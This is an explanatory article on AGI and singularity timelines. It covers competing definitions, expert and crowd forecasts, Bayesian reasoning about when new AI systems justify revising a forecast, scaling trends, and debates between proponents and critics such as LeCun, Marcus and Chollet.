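# Is the technological singularity closer since generative AI? How forecasters judge progress toward artificial general intelligence

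## What do "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast, usually because AI systems are improving AI systems, that nobody can predict the future from the past. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. For decades, both ideas interested mainly science fiction writers and a small circle of researchers. They drew wider attention after 2022, when image generators such as Midjourney began turning short descriptions into pictures and OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Many people concluded that AGI, and perhaps a singularity, was nearer than they had thought. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has since said that the singularity has already arrived. *SA experts split on whether the singularity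 has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts agreed on how to test that claim but reached different conclusions.

A good deal of the argument turns on what the two terms mean, and each has several meanings in circulation.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest idea behind the word "singularity" is an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended, but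 his argument about this feedback doesn't depend on the date.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, accepted the feedback but drew a different conclusion from it, about the limits of prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that once minds greater than ours drive events, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge said science fiction writers had already run into this problem, since their most careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could not describe. He allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence (computers, networks, links between people and machines, improved biology) and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

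Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, uses "the Singularity" to mean people merging with AI by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in data centres. He expects this around 2045, a date he reaches by extending price curves for computing. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. He expects AGI sooner, and told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted it for 2029, defining it as a computer that can do basically anything a human can.

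Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who favors Good's version, pointed out that the bold forms of these ideas contradict one another, although the modest forms are mutually supporting. If Kurzweil can use smooth curves to date inventions decades ahead, then Vinge is wrong that the future after smarter-than-human AI is unpredictable. If machines take over research and work at the speed of transistors, progress should outpace the old curves, so extending them to 2099 makes no sense.

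From here on, "singularity" means Good's intelligence explosion unless otherwise stated. People can look for its mechanism in AI laboratories. But nobody knows how to measure the distance to a limit on prediction, and Kurzweil's merger depends on nanotechnology as much as on AI.

### Working definitions of AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as more a family of related concepts than a threshold. But a forecast needs written conditions for deciding whether it came true. Most of the forecasts people quote use one of four sets of conditions.

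Two of these definitions come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

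The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones look like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Respondents to the occupations question first had to date the automation of particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and perhaps that made them think harder about physical work. Some may also have pictured actual adoption despite the instructions.

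The forecasting site Metaculus, which pools the predictions of volunteers, opened its question in August 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has four conditions, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives them in full. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to expose it as a machine;
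- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions, given suitable robot hardware;
- average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects, with no subject below 75%;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test, counting only its top answer to each.

The system must be unified enough to, for example, explain its own answers, which rules out four specialised programs joined together. A confident and credible statement from the developers is enough proof.

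The fourth definition belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and proven forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post has a different bar, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

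A hypothetical system runs entirely on servers and cannot control a robot. In every desk job, including accounting, law, programming and translation, it outperforms nine out of ten workers on 95% of their tasks, but it costs three times as much as the people it replaces.

| Definition | What the system must beat or do | Physical work? | Cost condition | Does the imagined system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
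| HLMI | Human workers at every task | Yes, read literally | Cheaper than people | No |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers in every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than people | No |
| Metaculus | Turing test, exam questions, programming problems, model car | Yes, the car | None | No, because of the car |
| LEAP | 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in desk jobs | No | At most five times human cost | Yes |

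Such a system would upend most office work, but the Metaculus question would stay open because the system could not assemble the model Ferrari. The reverse is also possible. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Metaculus conditions include nothing about long projects or new scientific insight. A system could therefore build the car, pass the tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

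These mismatches matter more because AI improves unevenly, rather than progressing from schoolchild to graduate to professor. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who would retire the term AGI, describes current abilities as "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others. AI may therefore meet different definitions of AGI years apart. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reported that four academics there believe AGI is already here.

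Definitions explain only some of the differences between forecasts, however. The Metaculus crowd expects AGI around 2030, under a definition that includes a robot. The median LEAP expert expects a version without a robot in 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century at all. If definitions alone explained the gap, the version without a robot would be expected sooner. Sarma and colleagues likewise note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

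### How developers train generative models

Generative models set off the current argument. Developers train them on large collections of text, images or other data until the models can produce new examples on request.

A language model starts as a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers set at random. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the network. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 2% gives a penalty of 3.9, while 50% gives a penalty of 0.7. The program shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

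This training produces a network that continues text but is not yet an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, people's ratings of competing answers, and mathematics and programming problems whose results a computer can check. To write a reply, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because text includes computer code and commands to other programs, the same process can operate software and carry out long tasks.

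Most of the image generators that became popular in 2022 use diffusion. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train a network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They do this at every noise level, from faint noise to pure static. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure static and a user's description, then subtracts a little of the estimated noise at a time until the image fits the description.

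General intelligence, if it comes, will be a by-product of better prediction and whatever the later training adds, because it is not the target of either procedure.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline assigns probabilities to the years in which a milestone might arrive. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, and the 25th percentile is the year by which that chance is 25%. At one point, the Metaculus forecast, with 1,499 contributors, had its 25th percentile in October 2026, its median in April 2030 and its 75th percentile in April 2038, with 1.7% of the probability on dates after 2199. "AGI in 2030" is a poor summary of that forecast because it leaves out the one-in-four chance of a date after April 2038.

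October 2026 has passed and the question is still open. This doesn't refute the forecast, which put the chance of that outcome at 75%, but the forecast ought to change. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would remove the 25% probability assigned to dates that have now passed and rescale the rest, lowering the chance of arrival by April 2030 from 50% to 25/75, or one third. Yet in late 2026 the Metaculus median was 15 April 2030, almost exactly where it had been. Either other news offset the effect of the passing time, or newcomers (the number of forecasters had risen to about 1,900) predicted earlier dates.

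Some forecasts also include a chance that the event never happens, which headlines tend to omit. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. The other 20% covers AGI after 2100, no AGI ever, and a panel that cannot agree. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes as likely as not some time after 2050.

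Survey medians also depend on how the answers are combined and how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement. For instance, a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can represent "perhaps never" only as a very late date. The median for HLMI was 17 years away among researchers who named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away among those who named a probability for a given year. Grace and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight.

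### From AGI to an intelligence explosion

All of these timelines end at AGI. Extending them to a singularity requires the further assumption that machines able to do AI research would make its progress accelerate uncontrollably.

Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Whether it keeps growing depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. If the number is 0.8 on average, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, including itself, and the process dies out. At 1.1, it keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit. AGI could exist in either case, because a machine could be as good as the best human researcher in a field where discoveries are getting harder to find.

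The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend partly on what drives it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops that run through better software, better chip technology and more chip production. New software takes the least time to pay off and new chip factories the most, so an explosion that needed factories would be delayed while they were built. Research can also be slowed by ambiguous goals and by the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The same report cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period in the coming years would match the AI progress of 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

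Researchers seem to treat the arrival of AGI and what follows it as separate questions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, their median date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely explosive technological progress would be within two years of HLMI, and the median answer was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For within thirty years of HLMI, it was 80% in all three surveys. These are round numbers from a few hundred people, so a small shift could have gone undetected, but there was no change comparable to the 13-year one. The 25 leading researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading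 companies.

Evidence for AGI is therefore not necessarily evidence for a singularity. A model that can draft contracts, diagnose rashes and paint has breadth, which is relevant to AGI. But its breadth doesn't show whether each round of AI research makes the next round easier or harder. We can only find that out by studying the research itself.

AGI does not have to come first, either. Toner lists fully automated AI research as a separate milestone that could lead to an intelligence explosion. A system that did only AI research, and did it very well, might start the feedback loop without meeting any of the four definitions in the table.

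## When does a new AI system justify an earlier forecast?

People who say that AGI is "closer" can mean three different things. They may mean only that time has passed. If AGI arrives in 2047, it was a year closer in 2023 than in 2022. They may mean that new evidence supports an earlier arrival date than previously forecast. Or they may mean that more people now expect AGI soon, for whatever reason.

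The wait until a forecast date can shrink because time passes or because forecasters revise the date. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, so six of the seven years by which the wait fell were due to the passage of time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median moved from 2060 to 2047 and the wait fell from 38 years to 24, with 13 of those 14 years due to revision.

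If someone has said every year since 2000 that AGI is 20 years away, their predicted date has moved back a year every year. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the expected wait for an event with the same chance of happening every year doesn't get shorter as time passes.

A survey cannot show whether evidence justified a revision, because opinions about AI also move for other reasons. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Wiblin (2026) observes that the mood has swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. People also sometimes change their minds because they notice an old error. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, then more than doubled it soon after. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) wonders whether any news justified the change and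 allows that the first number may have been wrong.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster considers two possibilities, a "near path" on which the median wait for AGI is 10 years and a "far path" on which it is 40. On each path, the yearly chance of AGI stays constant until it arrives. The forecaster gives the near path a probability of 20% and the far path 80%.

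The chance of AGI within ten years is 50% on the near path and about 16% on the far path, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 16%, or about 23%.

Then a company releases an astonishing system. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of near to far, after = odds before × (probability of such a system on the near path ÷ its probability on the far path)

The odds of the near path start at 1 to 4. If the system was twice as likely on that path as otherwise, the odds become 2 to 4, a probability of one third. If it was ten times as likely, they become 10 to 4, which makes the near path more likely than not.

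| Likelihood of the system on the near path, relative to the far path | Probability of the near path | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (or no system yet) | 20% | 23% | 30 years |
| Twice | 33% | 27% | 24 years |
| Ten times | 71% | 40% | 14 years |

A new AI system justifies an earlier forecast if it would have been more surprising on a path to late AGI than on a path to early AGI. If the system was about equally likely on both paths, it should leave the forecast unchanged, however impressive it is. Even a dull result can be important if it was much more likely on one path than on the other.

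In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Wiblin thought this was very cool but did not revise his timeline, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. He cared more about a café in Stockholm where an AI system manages two baristas. The café had sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI had also ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no way to cook them. Wiblin said he would revise his timeline a lot if AI systems running shops like this began to compete successfully with human managers, because he is much less sure that AI will get good at messy work.

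This was a judgement about mathematics as of July. Wiblin even said he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more there. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had moved from expecting superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields with checkable answers. Whether that progress justifies such a large revision depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics. If AI would be just as likely to make the same progress in mathematics in a world where research judgement stays out of reach for decades, the ratio is near one and the progress justifies little change to the forecast.

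### Progress that was already in the forecast

A forecaster who expects AI to improve quickly should not revise the forecast date each time it does. This is hard because a new system is more concrete than a forecast. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory that predicted a change in the trend, but using one of the new models in 2023 still shocked him. He writes that his gut updated even though his head was not surprised, and concludes that his gut had been failing to use information he already had.

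One remedy is to write down what one expected and compare it with what happened. Wiblin did roughly this for the first half of 2026. The length of software tasks that AI systems could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling every four months. He thought this was impressive but didn't change his forecast because of it, since it continued the existing trend. But useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone anticipated. AI's continued weakness at messy tasks suggested a longer timeline. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year, a modest revision given that, by his account, the mood of the whole industry had reversed in those six months.

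*Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Alexander, 2024) argues that a dramatic event should usually change a forecast only slightly, and uses pandemics as an example. Someone is undecided between two theories, that laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or that they do so in 10%. Proof that a leak caused COVID should raise this person's estimate for the next decade from about 21% to 27.5%. The change is small because both theories already allowed for such an event. Alexander grants exceptions for events that expose a flaw in the forecaster's model, and for events that seemed so unlikely that one occurrence is enough to overturn the model.

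Two forecasters could disagree about how much ChatGPT should change a forecast and both be right, because they had started with different expectations. Someone who in 2021 thought that fluent conversation was decades away had good reason to make a large revision when ChatGPT appeared, but someone who had been extrapolating from earlier language models did not.

### Can a forecaster predict the next revision?

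If a forecaster knew that next year's evidence would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 30%, their forecast should already be 30%. People often conclude from this that the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. Yudkowsky has complained that others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and asked whether Metaculus forecasters know what they are doing wrong.

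*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains why the conclusion is too strong. Only the average revision has to be zero. Suppose that a new system is 99% likely to appear next year on the near path and 90% likely on the far path. The forecaster should then be 92% sure that the system will appear and that the chance of AGI within ten years will rise, from 22.7% to 23.3%. In the other 8% of cases, the system fails to appear and the chance falls to 16.7%. (These figures ignore the year that passes.) The direction is easy to predict, but the probable small rise and the improbable large fall cancel out. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, states the principle this way.

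Forecasts can also drift steadily as time passes. If ten years went by without AGI or any other news, the probability of the near path in the example would fall from 20% to 13%, and the median wait would *grow* from 30 years to more than 33. Lewis points out that forecasters regularly, and rightly, lower their estimates slightly as a deadline approaches and nothing happens.

The averaging rule still limits how much forecasters can expect their estimates to change. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their probability for something will grow *x*-fold. A sceptic who gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 must therefore think there is at least a 75% chance that their estimate will never reach 20%. If the sceptic can easily imagine next year's systems raising it to 20%, 5% is too low today.

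### A long run of revisions in one direction

A single surprise is weak evidence, since some systems are bound to beat expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a researcher says that two models well above expectations did not change the researcher's forecast much by themselves. The researcher changed it when their successors beat expectations that already allowed for the first surprise. In the two-path example, seeing two independent systems, each twice as likely on the near path, would raise that path's probability to 50%.

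If the same training technique produced both systems, they aren't independent, and the second adds little new evidence. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* suggests that when someone's forecasts trend steadily, one possible explanation is that they are counting the same information repeatedly.

Another explanation is that the forecaster keeps correcting forecasts without correcting the wrong assumption behind them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 that the best AI systems would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of the year. In February, a new model was already at an estimated 12 hours. Cotra traced the error to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which came from data going back to 2019. Extrapolating the faster trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours. Raising the forecast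 a little after each new model would have left the rule of thumb in place, so the forecasts would still have tended to be too low.

Such errors compound. In 2020 Cotra published a well-known forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) finds that its main fault was assuming that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, when the figure turned out to be about 200%. After five years at those rates, actual efficiency would be about 65 times the assumed level. Anyone who kept the assumption and only reacted to each new system would have been surprised in the same direction year after year.

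A long run of revisions in one direction is a reason to check the assumptions, but it doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that uses only the record of a person's changing probabilities. For a rational forecaster, total movement (the sum of the squared changes) should on average equal the uncertainty removed. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than there should have been, which is some evidence against the idea that forecasters generally update too slowly. But the test requires probabilities. If a person reports only an expected value, such as an expected date, Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence could be rational. Medians are no easier to judge, because the averaging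 rule doesn't have to hold for them.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes how a crowd forecast that averages old predictions with new ones will move gradually toward the new ones as more people make predictions, even if nobody is slow to react.

### Where the method can fail

Bayes' rule shifts belief only among hypotheses that someone has thought of. *Update more slowly!* gives the example of a self-described psychic who produces a coin and correctly calls heads three times in a row. Three correct calls are eight times as likely if she can foresee coin flips as if she is guessing. This would be decent evidence that she is psychic if those were the only two explanations, but she supplied the coin, and it might have two heads.

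The AI example has a similar gap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that generative models will go on becoming more impressive for years without leading to AGI, which needs some quite different idea. Call this the detour, and suppose the probability of the far path falls to 60% to make room for it. AGI takes as long on the detour as on the far path, so the chance of AGI within ten years is still 23%. But impressive systems are as likely on the detour as on the near path. The system that raised the chance to 40% now raises it only to 31%, because much of the probability that leaves the far path goes to the detour. Many sceptics about language models believe something like this, and a more fluent model gives them little reason to change their minds.

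The ratio is also a judgement. Nobody can look up how likely GPT-4 was in a world where AGI is 40 years off, and people who start from the same odds but choose ratios of two and ten end up at 27% and 40%. Arguing at length doesn't necessarily close such gaps. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

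Finally, the public sees only a selection of the evidence. Wiblin noted that OpenAI had not said how much computing it used on other open problems before the geometry result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any given problem on the near path and a 1% chance on the far path. If the company tried one problem and solved it, that success was ten times as likely on the near path. But if it tried a hundred problems and announced only that it had solved something, an announcement was practically certain on the near path and 63% likely on the far path. The ratio is then about 1.6, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises to 26% instead of 40%. People also remember evidence selectively, whether they are enthusiasts who recall the theorem or sceptics who recall the 120 eggs.

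## What did ChatGPT and the image generators show about the road to general intelligence?

ChatGPT surprised the public much more than it surprised people who followed AI research. In 2020, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. It finished training a better family of models, GPT-3.5, in early 2022. It then tuned one of them for conversation to make ChatGPT, which came out that November. OpenAI had already reported in January 2022 that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model presumably knew less than the large one, so the tuning must have helped mainly by making existing abilities easier to use.

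Google also had a chatbot, but John Hennessy, the chairman of its parent company Alphabet, said soon afterwards that Google had hesitated to turn it into a product because such systems sometimes give wrong or toxic answers. According to PC Gamer's *Experts say the AI singularity could be here in the next two decades*, Hennessy also said that some people had thought AGI was 40 or 50 years away, and that everybody's estimate had probably shortened by 10 or 20 years. He suggested that the singularity might be "closer than we thought", but by "singularity" he meant only the point where computers become more capable than people.

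In *ChatGPT is Not a Technological Singularity*, Lemire was astonished that ChatGPT could pass the programming course he teaches, but he offered to bet that AI would barely change measured productivity by the end of 2024. Gary Grossman, writing in VentureBeat, compared generative AI to a foreshock, a tremor that comes before a large earthquake. Seismologists can identify a foreshock only after the larger earthquake has happened, so the comparison assumes that a larger change will follow generative AI.

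The launch of ChatGPT is weaker evidence about the road to AGI than the abilities of the models behind it.

### One training method, many abilities

Earlier AI systems mostly did one thing each. A chess program, for example, could not translate. Language models learned to translate, summarise, write software and answer exam questions from the same training, without anyone programming in each ability separately. Learning to predict text can have this effect because the text is so varied. Being able to do physics, for instance, helps a model predict the next token in a worked physics solution. If general intelligence is largely a collection of such abilities, and one procedure produces most of them, the road to AGI is shorter than if each ability needs its own invention.

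The usual objection is that the models match patterns without understanding anything. François Chollet, an AI researcher who spent nine years at Google, makes this objection more precise in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. He describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it, and the model runs that program, a process Chollet calls "memorize, fetch, apply". Such a system could become skilled at any task given enough training data, but it could not cope with a task unlike those it had seen. Passing an exam does not answer this objection, because the model may have read thousands of similar exams.

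Chollet had designed a test of the difference, ARC-AGI-1, in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. A brute-force search through possible programs, however, could reach about 50%.

Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but these scores came from puzzles that the organisers had held back. Chollet accepted the result, saying that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

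A harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes and 98.6% when it could use OpenAI's memory features. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It worked out each game's rules and recorded them in a shorthand it invented as it played.

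It is hard to describe that as fetching a stored program. If "understanding" means coping with problems unlike those in the training data, current systems have a good deal of it, while those of 2022 had little. If it means something more that no test could detect, it is unclear why a forecast of what machines will be able to do should depend on it. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

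### Predictable gains from more computing power

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's average penalty for wrong predictions falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. Roughly,

penalty ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the penalty by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The relation held across models whose training budgets differed by a factor of more than a million. Developers could therefore be fairly confident that a larger model would be better before they paid for it. People who knew this relation were less surprised by GPT-4 than others were.

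By the same formula, halving the penalty takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. For some years, developers have increased the computing power behind leading models more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms have also roughly tripled what each unit can achieve each year, so effective computing power has grown about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes five and a half years. With better chips alone, which improve by about 35% a year, it would take 46 years. The argument from scaling therefore depends partly on spending continuing to rise.

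The formula also doesn't predict which abilities appear at which penalty. Hennessy noted in early 2023 that each jump in size seemed to let models do new tasks, and added, "We don't know where that's going to plateau."

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, called language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI in 2023. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and he left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs. His argument is partly about data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* gives his estimate that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life (some 1.7 megabytes per second over about 16,000 waking hours). On this view, text is a limited source of data that developers have nearly used up, while a small child has learned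 how objects behave from visual data that language models are not trained on.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because equal numbers of bytes need not hold equal amounts of information. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment earlier, whereas people write things down because they are worth telling. Developers now also train leading models on images and sound. They generate more data by letting a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then training on the attempts that succeed. This supply doesn't run out, though it is best suited to mathematics and programming.

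LeCun grants that language models are good at those two subjects. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of his October talk in Seoul, reports his explanation that both subjects involve predictable sequences, while most of the physical world does not. He pointed out that no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, yet any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

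LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun does not want the model to predict every pixel, because most visual detail is unpredictable and a generator can only invent it. The architecture he favours, JEPA, turns video into an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and makes its predictions in that representation. He says AMI Labs' versions can already flag physically impossible events in a video.

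Research on world models is promising but has so far produced little that competes with the leading language models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's own circle found current world models to be brittle. In October, LeCun and a colleague, Randall Balestriero, released a study. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* (2026), it claims that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would be a good argument for the importance of data, but it would not mean that the small model could perform the large one's tasks.

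If LeCun is right that language models will never control a robot well, they will never meet the literal definition of high-level machine intelligence. But they could still meet LEAP's desk-job definition soon.

### Failures that later models overcame

GPT-4 correctly answered that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. Less than a year earlier, in 2022, LeCun had given this as an example of something a model could never learn from text. He believed that no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

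AI researchers once thought that working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" would require real common sense, but language models now do it easily. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 got about 70% right, roughly matching those people. The argument is that so many supposedly fundamental limits turned out to be temporary that we should expect the same of the limits critics point to now.

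Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, replies that it remains easy to find new failures. When Google announced its image generator Imagen in 2022, it advertised a "deep level of language understanding". Google did not let sceptics try the system, but Marcus found published attempts to make it draw a horse riding an astronaut, and all of them had failed. (Image prompts of this kind also became the subject of a public bet.)

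In *Image generation*, Marcus describes testing Imagen 4 three years later. It was far better at drawing text, but it failed on the horse all four times. He also asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right that showed 3:20. The watch appeared on the wrong wrist and showed the wrong time. Image generators often struggled with any time except 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. He then asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, in case developers had trained newer models on his famous example. ChatGPT drew a tree growing out of the monkey and identified the mistake, but could not correct it.

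The point about reliability is fair, because someone who wants to hand over a job cares how often the system fails, whether or not the failures are the same as last year's. But people can check over time whether failures are still "easy to find". Chollet proposed in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, progress shows in how much effort it takes to find a new failure and how long the failure lasts. ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten for about five years. In July 2026, OpenAI was still trying to understand its GPT-5.6 model's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, and by September GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score.

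The test conditions partly explain some of those low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard test did not retain the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI retained it and condensed the older material, the score tripled. ARC Prize has kept the standard version alongside the modified one, arguing that a real AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

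Nobody has a complete record of which limits experts called fundamental and which of those AI systems later overcame. The failures that have been overcome are good evidence against the claim that a given task is impossible *because* the system only predicts text, but weaker evidence that every remaining limit will be overcome on schedule.

### Money, chips and researchers

The success of ChatGPT could bring AGI closer even if language models are the wrong technology. The same chips can train many kinds of neural network, and many of the people who have joined the field could work on other approaches. Fortune (2025) describes hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it, and confident forecasts of AGI help justify the spending.

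Chollet argued in 2024 that the boom had slowed progress. "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years," he said (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He said the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and language models had drawn attention away from everything else. LeCun describes a similar shift at Meta. He says Mark Zuckerberg supported the world-model project there, but in 2025 the company's AI organisation turned to catching up on language models, and LeCun left.

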